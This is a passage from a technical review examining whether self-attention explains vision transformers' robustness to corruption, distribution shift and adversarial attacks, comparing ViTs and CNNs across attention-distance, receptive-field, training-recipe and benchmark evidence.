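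Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, repeated the measurement on 5,000 images and varied the training data. After pre-training on JFT-300M (300 million images), ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had the same mixture of local and global heads in their lowest layers, and only global heads in their highest layers. When the same architectures were trained on ImageNet alone, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate.

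ViT-B/32 was an exception. It learned local heads even when trained only on ImageNet, and it was about as accurate with the small dataset as with the large one. In these three architectures, local attention in the early layers coincided with good accuracy.

More training data made the early layers of the two large ViTs more local, which fits poorly with the idea that longer attention distances make a model better. Raghu and colleagues did not test robustness, but anyone who attributes robustness to attention distance has to specify which layers should have long distances, because the early and late layers of a well-trained ViT behave differently.

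Attention distance seems to reflect a real difference in what the heads compute. Raghu and colleagues took groups of heads from the first block of a ViT, from the most local to the most global, and compared their outputs with the early layers of a ResNet using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores two layers as similar if the same images resemble each other in both. The more global the heads, the less similar they were to the ResNet. This comparison does not test whether those different features help on damaged images.

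### How gradients measure the effective receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the whole region of the image that could influence it. For example, three 3 by 3 convolutions in a row have a theoretical field of 7 by 7 pixels (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021). The effective receptive field is the part of this region that measurably influences the unit.

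Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure the influence of a pixel by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. The procedure is simple:

1. Run an image through the network and choose the unit at the centre of a layer.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at that unit and to 0 at all the others in the layer.
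3. Pass this gradient back through the network to the pixels.
4. Average the result over many images.
5. Count the pixels whose gradient exceeds a chosen fraction of the gradient at the centre.

Luo and colleagues set the cutoff at about 4.6% of the central value. A lower cutoff would make every field look larger, so measured sizes are comparable only if they use the same cutoff.

The effective field is smaller than the theoretical one because central pixels have more paths to the unit than outer pixels do. Suppose a single row of pixels passes through three layers of filters that are three pixels wide, with every weight equal to 1. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. For the seven pixels in the theoretical field, these numbers are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions, we multiply the horizontal and vertical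 counts, so the central pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

With more layers, the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters that are $k$ pixels wide, with equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The theoretical width is $n(k-1)+1$, which grows in proportion to depth, but $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of depth. It grows almost in proportion to the width of the filters, or kernels, so large kernels are an efficient way to widen the field:

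| Layers | Kernel width | Theoretical width | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 15 | 3 | 31 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| 1 | 31 | 31 pixels | 8.9 pixels |
| 120 | 3 | 241 pixels | 8.9 pixels |

A single 31×31 kernel has the same theoretical receptive field as a stack of 15 3×3 kernels, but its effective receptive field is nearly three times as wide. Matching that width with 3×3 kernels takes 120 layers.

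The formula assumes a linear network, but real networks also have effective fields much smaller than their theoretical ones. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Another ResNet, for CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the images, yet its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The size of the effective field therefore depends on training as well as architecture. Skip connections make it smaller, while downsampling and filters with gaps between their pixels make it larger.

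### Comparing the two measures

Mean attention distance describes one head in one layer, while the effective receptive field reflects every operation between the pixels and the chosen unit, including the feed-forward layers and skip connections. A ViT layer with long attention distances can therefore have an effective receptive field concentrated in one place.

Raghu and colleagues computed effective receptive fields for ViTs and ResNets on 32 images. Fields in the lower layers were larger in ViTs than in ResNets. They grew gradually with depth in the ResNets but became much more global about halfway through the ViTs. A ViT patch in a late layer still depended strongly on the pixels at its own position. This dependence was much weaker when they measured the output of the later attention layers before the skip connection added the earlier vector back.

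The gradient measure describes only the effect of very small pixel changes, not of large ones such as fog or a black square. It also describes a single unit rather than the final prediction. A ResNet averages its last feature map over all positions before classifying, so its prediction can depend on the entire image even if each unit has a narrow field. A wider field adds the ability to combine details from distant parts of the image before that average.

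### Why attention weights need not show information flow

An attention weight determines how much of a value vector a patch receives, but value vectors differ in length. Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.9 to a neighbour 16 pixels away, whose value vector has length 1, and 0.1 to a patch 200 pixels away, whose value vector has length 20. The neighbour's contribution has length 0.9 and the distant patch's has length 2. The average distance is 34 pixels when weighted by attention, but 143 pixels when weighted by the length of the contributions. If all the value vectors are identical, the head has the same output whatever its attention weights are.

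Skip connections make the weights still harder to interpret, because attention changes a patch only slightly when the patch's existing vector is much longer than the output of attention. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the two lengths for both attention and feed-forward layers, and found that skip connections carried much more of the signal in a ViT than in a ResNet.

The patch vectors changed substantially in the first half of the ViT and much less in the second half, where most heads attend widely. Long distances in the late layers may therefore describe attention that has little effect on the patches. The class token stayed nearly the same in the first half and changed in the second. A standard ViT makes its prediction from this token, but the formula for mean attention distance leaves it out, so the metric does not measure the attention that most directly affects the prediction.

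Vectors in later layers also contain information from other patches, so a patch can receive distant information by attending to a neighbour that collected it in an earlier layer. Attention Rollout, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used to draw attention maps, partly accounts for this mixing by averaging the attention weights over heads and multiplying the resulting matrices from all the layers. But it uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the length of the value vectors.

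Some patches attract attention for reasons unrelated to their content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) describes patch vectors with unusually large norms, which ViTs reuse for internal computation and which occur mostly in uninformative background areas. If many patches attend to one of these, the mean attention distance depends largely on its position, as with the heads that attend to one corner or one central patch.

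### Paul and Chen's table of attention modules

Paul and Chen cite the attention distances that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured, but do not correlate them with robustness. They reason that attention helps a model learn how parts of an image relate, and that this may explain ViTs' better scores. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with seven CNNs that contain some form of attention, and with ViT S/16. All these models were trained only on standard ImageNet.

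The CNNs use three kinds of module. Global context blocks add a summary of the whole feature map to each position. Gather-excite blocks collect information from a wide area and use it to strengthen or weaken local features. Selective kernels let the network adjust the balance between filters of different sizes. The last column of the table is a score for detecting images from unfamiliar classes, and higher is better in all three tests:

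| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.1% | 25.3% | 16.8 |
| EfficientNetV2, global context | 13.7 million | 7.4% | 32.7% | 20.3 |
| ResNet-L, gather-excite | 31.1 million | 5.1% | 29.9% | 21.6 |
| ResNet-M, gather-excite | 21.1 million | 5.0% | 29.3% | 22.1 |
| ResNet-S, gather-excite | 8.2 million | 2.5% | 25.0% | 17.7 |
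| ResNet-18, selective kernels | 12.0 million | 1.8% | 23.0% | 16.7 |
| ResNet-34, selective kernels | 22.3 million | 3.5% | 26.8% | 18.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50, selective kernels | 27.5 million | 6.1% | 28.3% | 20.6 |
| ViT S/16 | 22 million | 6.4% | 26.1% | 22.5 |

Most of the models with attention beat ResNet-50, and Paul and Chen conclude that adding attention is usually a good choice for robustness. But the ViT, which relies on attention most, is not clearly the most robust. It has the best anomaly score, but EfficientNetV2 beats it on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with fewer parameters. On ImageNet-R, five of the seven CNNs with attention modules do better than the ViT, which is less than one point ahead of ResNet-50.

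The table also doesn't compare the same network, trained in the same way, with and without the attention module, so it can't isolate the effect of attention. EfficientNetV2 differs from ResNet-50 throughout its design, and the three gather-excite models differ widely from one another. Paul and Chen acknowledge that the CNNs and the ViT were trained with different configurations, particularly in regularisation, and that they did not investigate its effect. The ViT was trained with strong regularisation to make up for the small training set. Paul and Chen do not list clean accuracies alongside these scores, so we can't tell how much of each gain is effective robustness.

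The ResNet-50 baseline is another problem, because ImageNet-A was designed to be hard for ResNet-50. Its ImageNet-R accuracy in this table, 25.3%, is well below the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Paul and Chen scored the models over all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 200 in the test. That would not necessarily change the ranking if they scored every model the same way.

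Attention distance in the ViT sense requires each patch to have a set of weights over all the others. Gather-excite blocks and selective kernels do not provide these weights, so even a well-controlled version of the table would not test attention distance.

### Restricting and spreading attention

A direct test changes the attention of one model and measures what happens. Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, made a series of changes to DeiT-Ti, a small ViT. In one version, patches could attend only to others in the same local window, as in Swin. These are the accuracies on clean images and under FGSM, the one-step attack:

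| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 22.3% | 31% |
| Attention within local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% | 30% |
| Convolution in the feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 31.9% | 43% |
| Average pooling instead of a class token | 72.4% | 28.4% | 39% |
| No positional embedding | 68.3% | 15.8% | 23% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that local windows may harm robustness, perhaps because they break long-range connections. With local windows, accuracy under attack fell by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 3.1, but the model kept nearly the same share of its clean accuracy under attack. The loss of robustness may therefore only reflect the model's lower clean accuracy.

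By contrast, adding convolution to the feed-forward layers raised accuracy under attack by 9.6 points and clean accuracy by only 1.7. This change adds a way for neighbouring patches to exchange information and leaves global attention in place. Replacing the class token with an average over patches also raised accuracy much more under attack than on clean images, without changing how far the patches could attend. The table suggests that a ViT's robustness to FGSM depends more on other parts of the design than on the reach of attention, although a one-step attack is weak evidence because gradient masking can make it fail.

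Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, changed which patches receive attention. They noticed that in many ViTs nearly all the patches attend to the same few patches, a problem they call token overfocusing. Adding Gaussian noise to an image often shifted attention to an entirely different set of patches.

Their attention diversification loss penalises similarity between the rows of the attention matrix. After setting very small weights to zero, it computes the cosine similarity between each patch's row $\hat A_i$ and the average row $\bar A$:

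$$L_{\mathrm{ADL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}.$$

If all 196 patches attend only to one shared patch, every row is the same and the loss is 1. If each attends to a different patch, the loss is $1/\sqrt{196}$, or about 0.07. The formula does not include distance, so the loss is the same whether those different patches are near or far.

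Guo and colleagues added this loss when training RVT-B, a larger version of the model that Mao and colleagues built from their most helpful components. Clean accuracy stayed at 82.6%, while mCE fell from 46.8 to 45.2 and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 28.5% to 30.8%. For another robust transformer, FAN-B-Hybrid, mCE fell from 46.1 to 44.4 and clean accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Higher clean accuracy cannot explain these robustness gains, so the results are better evidence than the table of attention modules. But the improvements are small, and the loss may have changed other properties of the network.

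Guo and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, where effective robustness did not track how redundant the attention rows were. The two studies changed attention in different ways, so less redundant attention may help only under some kinds of training, or Guo and colleagues' gains may come from another effect of the loss.

When Guo and colleagues averaged each patch vector in FAN-B-Hybrid with its immediate neighbours before attention, mCE also improved, from 46.1 to 45.6, but clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.6%. A version that learned how widely to average around each patch reached an mCE of 44.9 and a clean accuracy of 84.3%. Averaging neighbours can cancel some of the noise in individual patches, which may explain the benefit without involving long-range attention.

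### Larger kernels in CNNs

If a larger effective receptive field explains robustness, CNNs with large kernels should be more robust than those with small ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested RepLKNet, a CNN with kernels of up to 31 by 31, on the benchmarks that Paul and Chen used. RepLKNet-31B had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 36.5, compared with 45.5 for ViT L-16 and 58.3 for BiT m-r101x3. At the highest severity, it performed about as well as a ViT-L on average across 19 corruptions. It also tolerated hidden patches far better than ordinary CNNs did.

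These results show that a model without self-attention can be at least as robust to corruption as a ViT. They don't establish kernel size as the reason, because RepLKNet is newer than BiT and differs from it in more than kernel size. Chen and colleagues chose models with similar clean accuracy and ImageNet-21k pre-training, which rules out those two explanations, but other differences in architecture or the training recipe could still explain the gap in robustness.

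*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) varied kernel size within one type of network. Each of the network's three stages used kernels of width 3, 5, 7 or 9, giving 64 combinations. Larger kernels did not generally improve adversarial robustness in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with four attacks, including AutoAttack.

Larger kernels began to help noticeably when the team enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels, particularly on Tiny-ImageNet. But enlarging the images made the networks less robust overall, so the team still recommends 3 by 3 kernels. Larger kernels may add little on small images because several layers of small kernels can already cover much of the image. Chen and colleagues report that RepLKNet beat a ViT and a ResNet under FGSM and PGD, but they used larger images and compared whole architectures, so the two studies do not directly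 conflict. The controlled experiment tested only adversarial attacks, so it does not show whether kernel size affects robustness to fog or blur.

### Knowing where the patches are

In a standard ViT, any patch can attend to any other, but the model needs positional information to represent how the patches are arranged. Removing the positional embedding from DeiT-Ti reduced the share of clean accuracy retained under FGSM from 31% to 23%, a much larger effect than restricting attention to local windows.

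Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, studied this with ViTs of about 22 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. One group of models used learned, sinusoidal or rotary positional encodings to represent location, and another model had no positional encoding. A control model used a learned encoding, but Mannes shuffled the image patches at every training step so that no position code referred to a fixed place in the image.

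Mannes measured fragility as the share of clean accuracy that a model lost under a distortion. Under heavy JPEG compression, fragility was about 0.30 for the rotary encoding, 0.43 for the learned and sinusoidal encodings, and 0.66 for the model without an encoding and the control. Under blur, the order was similar but the differences were smaller, with fragility ranging from about 0.15 for the rotary encoding to 0.30 for no encoding.

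All of these models could attend across the whole image, so that ability alone did not protect them. The control is especially useful because it had the same positional parameters as the model with a learned encoding, but shuffling kept it from learning where each patch belonged. However, shuffling also makes the training task harder, and relative measures such as fragility do not fully remove the effect of differences in clean accuracy.

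Mannes also weakened a trained model's learned encoding by multiplying it by a factor below 1. Reducing the factor from 1 to 0.4 raised fragility from 0.43 to 0.63. To test whether the model still organised patches by position, Mannes shuffled the patches and checked whether vectors at neighbouring positions became more similar after the first block. This effect disappeared at a factor of 0.4, and weakening the encoding further raised fragility only slightly.

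The match is suggestive, but the models were not trained with weakened encodings, so some of the added fragility may come from the unfamiliar input. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the loss of spatial organisation from the change in the encoding's strength, and limits the conclusions to JPEG compression and blur in small models.

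## Pre-training data, training recipe and architecture as rival explanations

Attention is only one of many differences between ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3. Strong data augmentation, for example, might make a model more tolerant of masks, less sensitive to added waves and more accurate on ImageNet-C, without attention contributing to these gains.

Paul and Chen matched the pre-training dataset and, roughly, the number of parameters, but not the optimiser or the use of dropout. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue that parameter counts are a poor measure of what a model can learn. ViT L-32 has about as many parameters as ViT L-16, but its larger patches give it a quarter as many vectors to process. It therefore needs only a quarter of the computation per image, and its published clean accuracy is about four points lower.

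### How much data and training contribute

Paul and Chen's own results show that pre-training has a large effect on robustness. On ImageNet-A, ViT B-16 scored 8.6% after pre-training on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class dataset, and 21.7% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. BiT r101x3 rose from 4.3% to 10.4% with the same change. The ViT gained more points, but both models ended up at about two and a half times their starting accuracy, so the attention-based model did not benefit much more, proportionally, than the convolutional one. The models pre-trained on the larger dataset also trained for longer, so these figures do not separate the effect of more images from that of more training.

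In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues report a similar comparison for the transformer Swin and the CNN ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers but has no self-attention. Their results let readers compare the effect of data with that of architecture. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Model | Training data | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
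|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | standard ImageNet only | 83.7% | 35.8% | 51.7% | 38.3% |
| Swin-B | standard ImageNet only | 83.1% | 34.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | with ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | with ImageNet-21k | 84.8% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 45.4% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy on the three shifted datasets by 10 to 17 points, while the two architectures differed by only 1 to 6 points when trained on the same data, with the CNN ahead. A researcher who compared the pre-trained Swin-B with the ConvNeXt-B trained on standard ImageNet would find Swin-B 14 points ahead on ImageNet-A and might wrongly attribute that lead to attention.

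Changing the training method can also improve robustness without changing the data or architecture. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022) describes training a ViT on clean and adversarial images together, with dropout switching off the same units for both. ViT-B gained 1.82 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet without extra data, and its robustness to shifted data improved.

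### The factor of 4.3 on ImageNet-A

Paul and Chen report in their abstract that a ViT with fewer parameters and similar pre-training reaches 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times that of a comparable BiT. The ViT is L-16, and elsewhere they call BiT m-r101x3 comparable to it in size.

A table in their appendix does not support that factor for this pair. It lists each BiT's accuracy when trained on ImageNet-1k, the gain from ImageNet-21k, and the further gain from switching to a ViT. For r101x3, the first two figures are 4.29 and 6.14, so BiT m-r101x3 scores 10.4% and ViT L-16, at 28.1%, is about 2.7 times as accurate. For r101x1, they are 3.11 and 3.30, so BiT m-r101x1 scores 6.4% and ViT L-16 is about 4.4 times as accurate. The published factor thus seems to come from BiT m-r101x1, which has 45 million parameters. ViT L-16 has nearly seven times as many, not fewer.

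Even the factor of 2.7 may owe much to image preparation. Pinto and colleagues first gave every model the standard treatment, which shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. They then repeated the tests with the settings that timm, a library of pre-trained image models, recommends for each model:

| Model | Clean, standard | Clean, recommended | ImageNet-A, standard | ImageNet-A, recommended |
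|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 26.9% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.2% | 84.2% | 27.1% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 84.3% | 47.1% | 46.4% |

With the same weights and photographs, switching from the standard settings to the recommended ones nearly doubled BiT-R101x3's accuracy on ImageNet-A and hardly affected the ViTs' accuracy. ViT-L/16 was 1.7 times as accurate as BiT-R101x3 with the standard settings, but less accurate than it with the recommended ones.

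Pinto and colleagues used the standard settings for their main results because choosing settings separately for each model risks fitting them to the test set. For BiT, though, the recommended settings seem fairer, since they bring its clean accuracy close to the published 84.7%. The standard settings may also explain why BiT scored only 79% on unmasked images in Paul and Chen's masking test, since Pinto and colleagues got 78.2% with those settings. If so, the settings may also have put BiT at a disadvantage in Paul and Chen's other experiments. Pinto and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C, so their results do not show whether the settings affect the 13-point mCE gap.

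### Attacks: the activation function and the augmentation

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two models of similar size, DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 25 million). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, reaching clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9% respectively. Training differed only in the optimiser and augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW and three strong augmentations, while ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and none of the three.

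Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Relative to the pixel range, this budget equals Paul and Chen's 0.002, which applied to a range twice as wide. DeiT-S lost its small lead at the common budget of 4/255, where both models scored 0%.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially. DeiT-S came out about eight points ahead under a 100-step PGD attack, until they changed the activation function in ResNet-50. ResNets normally use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GELU turns −1 into −0.16 and 1 into 0.84, and its slope changes smoothly in between. These are the accuracies with a budget of 4/255:

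| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The new activation function closed the whole gap. Because the experiment changed only this component of ResNet-50, it is strong evidence that the activation function, not attention, accounted for DeiT-S's lead. The result does not mean that architecture is irrelevant to adversarial robustness, since an activation function is part of the architecture. It also covers only one pair of fairly small models.

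The training recipe made just as large a difference. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S adversarially with ResNet-50's optimiser and without strong augmentation, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's. When they tried parts of DeiT-S's recipe on ResNet-50, adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations. DeiT-S itself reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack until the team introduced the augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs. Comparing two architectures under identical training may therefore be unfair, because a recipe that suits one may fail on the other.

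Patch attacks, which heavily alter small areas of the image, gave a similar result without adversarial training. Under an attack with four textured patches, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the gap came from CutMix, one of DeiT-S's augmentations, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and so gets the model used to foreign patches. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%. With all three of DeiT-S's augmentations it scored 48.6%, and with the best combination, CutMix and RandAugment, 52.4%. Training on disrupted images may also explain some of the difference that Naseer and colleagues found in masking tests, where they compared a heavily augmented DeiT-S with ResNet-50.

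Mondal and Jagtap's review of the wider literature reaches the same verdict on PGD attacks.

### Distribution shift: ConvNeXt without attention

Pinto and colleagues object to the way Bai and colleagues matched their models. DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs with more regularisation, and it performs well below its best when both are cut back. Pinto and colleagues therefore compared publicly released models trained with their usual recipes. Matching the training helps to isolate the effect of architecture, while comparing each model at its best helps someone choose a model.

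All the models in this table had ImageNet-21k pre-training, and all the accuracies are with the recommended image settings.

| Model | Self-attention | Parameters | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x3 | no | 387 million | 84.2% | 53.1% | 50.1% | 36.3% | 73.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | yes | 304 million | 84.3% | 46.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 74.2% |
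| ConvNeXt-B | no | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% | 75.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | no | 196 million | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 76.8% |
| Swin-L | yes | 195 million | 86.0% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% | 76.5% |

BiT and ViT-L/16 have nearly equal clean accuracy here, so a large difference on shifted data is also a difference in effective robustness. ViT-L/16 leads by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 10 on ImageNet-Sketch, which suggests that it recognises drawings and other renditions better. But it trails by 7 points on ImageNet-A, even though that dataset's images were chosen to fool a ResNet.

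ConvNeXt-B has no self-attention and less than a third of ViT-L/16's parameters, yet it does slightly better on renditions and sketches. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are more closely matched in size and clean accuracy, and differ by no more than about a point on any of the shifted datasets. Attention is therefore not necessary for robustness to these shifts. It might still contribute to the robustness of ViTs, since a CNN could reach the same accuracy in another way. Pinto and colleagues suspect that features ConvNeXt borrowed from transformers, such as GELU and layer normalisation, help narrow the gap with ViTs, but they warn that too many design and training choices interact for anyone to be sure.

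They also tested the idea that global attention helps a model find robust features instead of shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph and trained each model to sort the pairs into two classes, using pairs in which either half was enough to give the answer. Every model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the level of guessing, when they randomised the digits, but stayed above 95% when they randomised the photographs. Both ViTs and CNNs had learned the simple digits and largely ignored the photographs, even though attention allowed the ViTs to use both.

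Tests of texture and background show no clear advantage for attention either. On images whose texture comes from the wrong class, ViT-L/16 was the most accurate model (47.2%), but ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and Swin-L (30.1%) were less accurate than ConvNeXt-XL (37.0%). In Paul and Chen's background test, replacing a background from the right class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for ViT L-16 and only 4.6 for BiT m-r101x3. Paul and Chen still describe the ViT as more robust because it was more accurate with both kinds of background.

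The apparent advantage of ViTs in anomaly detection depends partly on the metric. Paul and Chen used the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the share of anomalies in the test set. With 2,000 anomalies and 10,000 ordinary images, random guessing scores about 17, and Paul and Chen's ResNet-50 scored 16.8. On the same mix, Pinto and colleagues found scores of 23.3 for the smallest BiT and 64.6 for ViT-L/16. When they treated ordinary images as the class to detect, the scores became 90.2 and 97.9. They prefer the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random anomaly a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary image, because it doesn't depend on the share of anomalies or on which class is the one to detect. ViT-L/16 had an AUROC of 90.6%, and the convolutional ConvNeXt-XL had 90.0%.

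### Corruption: what attention may still add

The case for attention is stronger for corruption than for attacks. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, although the two had equal clean accuracy and no extra training data. They first suspected the training recipe, as they had with patch attacks, but concluded from further experiments that changes to training had only subtle effects on robustness to corruption and that the transformer's "self-attention-like architecture" was the key. However, DeiT-S differs from ResNet-50 in more than attention, so this conclusion applies to the architecture as a whole.

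*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports a similar gap, with baseline CNNs that gained a good deal of clean accuracy but remained less robust than DeiT. Further architectural changes, without adding attention, let CNNs match or outperform transformers on shifted data. The paper disagrees with Bai and colleagues, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an ordinary ResNet's architecture can make it less robust even if the lack of attention is not the cause.

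In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) propose that attention itself could improve robustness by grouping patches that belong to the same object and filtering out noise in the process. To count the groups, they computed the similarity between every pair of patch vectors and counted the large eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Suppose two patches of a dog both have the vector (1, 0) and two patches of grass both have (0, 1). The matrix of their dot products has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so there are two groups. If the four patches instead had orthogonal vectors of length one, all four eigenvalues would be 1.

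They then fed random noise into a ViT-S. In the middle layers, the strength of the noise fell along with the number of large eigenvalues. In ResNet-50, the noise fell mainly where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. It levelled off across the ordinary convolution layers, and the total reduction was smaller than in the ViT-S.

This fits the grouping account, but it also fits plain smoothing. Averaging 25 patches with independent noise cuts the noise to a fifth whether or not the patches belong to the same object. If attention made all the patches alike, only one large eigenvalue would remain, and both the noise and the useful differences between objects would shrink. So the match between the two curves does not show that grouping protects the classifier.

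Zhou and colleagues support their account with a theoretical argument. If $X$ is a noisy input, $X'$ its clean version and $Z$ the output of a layer, a good noise filter should minimise

$$I(X,Z)-I(Z,X'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The layer should discard as much of the noisy input as it can while keeping what helps to predict the clean one. They show that, under certain assumptions, one step of an algorithm for this problem has the same form as self-attention, with the keys acting as the centres of clusters. The derivation ties the queries, keys and values to the statistics of the input, whereas an ordinary ViT learns them freely. Attention can therefore carry out this kind of filtering, but a trained ViT need not use it that way.

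More direct evidence comes from varying the number of attention heads while keeping the total number of channels (the entries in each patch vector) fixed. More heads improved robustness, but clean accuracy fell when each head had too few channels, and 32 channels per head was the best compromise. The experiment used only one type of model, so differences between CNNs and transformers cannot explain the result.

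Zhou and colleagues also designed FAN, a transformer that reweights channels according to the image, so that features from some heads count for more than others. A FAN with 28 million parameters had an mCE of 47.7, compared with 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T, 59.6 for Swin-T and 76.7 for ResNet-50, which are of similar size. A transformer can therefore still beat a modern CNN on corrupted images. But ConvNeXt-T, a CNN without self-attention, also beat Swin-T by 6.4 points, and its mCE was 23.5 points lower than that of ResNet-50, an older CNN.

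ViTs beat ResNets on corrupted images, but ConvNeXt and the large-kernel RepLKNet, which are also CNNs, perform strongly too. These findings could both hold if older ResNets are unusually fragile and the best CNNs are not. To isolate what attention adds, a researcher could replace the attention between patches in FAN with convolution, keep its channel reweighting and training recipe, and compare the two versions at equal clean accuracy.

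## Whether the measured properties predict robustness across many models

Paul and Chen measured most of their properties on only two or three models, too few to show that a property predicts robustness. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a property unrelated to robustness has a one-in-six chance of ranking them in the same order as robustness does. With five such properties, independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches is about 60%. Ten models can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so a perfect match by chance is very unlikely.

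### How a study of many models works

The researcher collects dozens of models, measures the property and the robustness of each one, and computes how closely the two agree. A common choice is the Spearman correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on the property and its rank on robustness. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. A value near zero does not rule out a relationship, because a property that helps up to a point and then does harm can also produce one.

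The choice of models matters as much as their number. If the collection mixes ViTs with old and new CNNs, a property may correlate with robustness only because both depend on the architecture. One remedy is to fix the architecture and vary the training, but then the results can't show whether the property explains a gap between two architectures, such as ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

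*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet without extra data. The training methods include data augmentation, adversarial training, self-supervised learning and newer general-purpose recipes. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves with the same image preprocessing, which avoids the problem that affected BiT's scores on ImageNet-A.

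They measured several biases that separate networks from human vision:

- Shape bias comes from images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Humans score about 0.96, and the original ResNet-50 scores 0.21.
- Low-frequency bias is a model's accuracy on low-pass images divided by its clean accuracy, averaged over four filter widths. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass images.
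- The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise most disturbs recognition. Its three measures are its width, its centre and the sensitivity at its peak.

They then correlated these biases with average accuracy on four groups of tests. One group used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and another used corrupted or naturally difficult images, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. The "concepts" group contained renditions, sketches and photographs restyled with the texture of paintings. The last group was a PGD attack.

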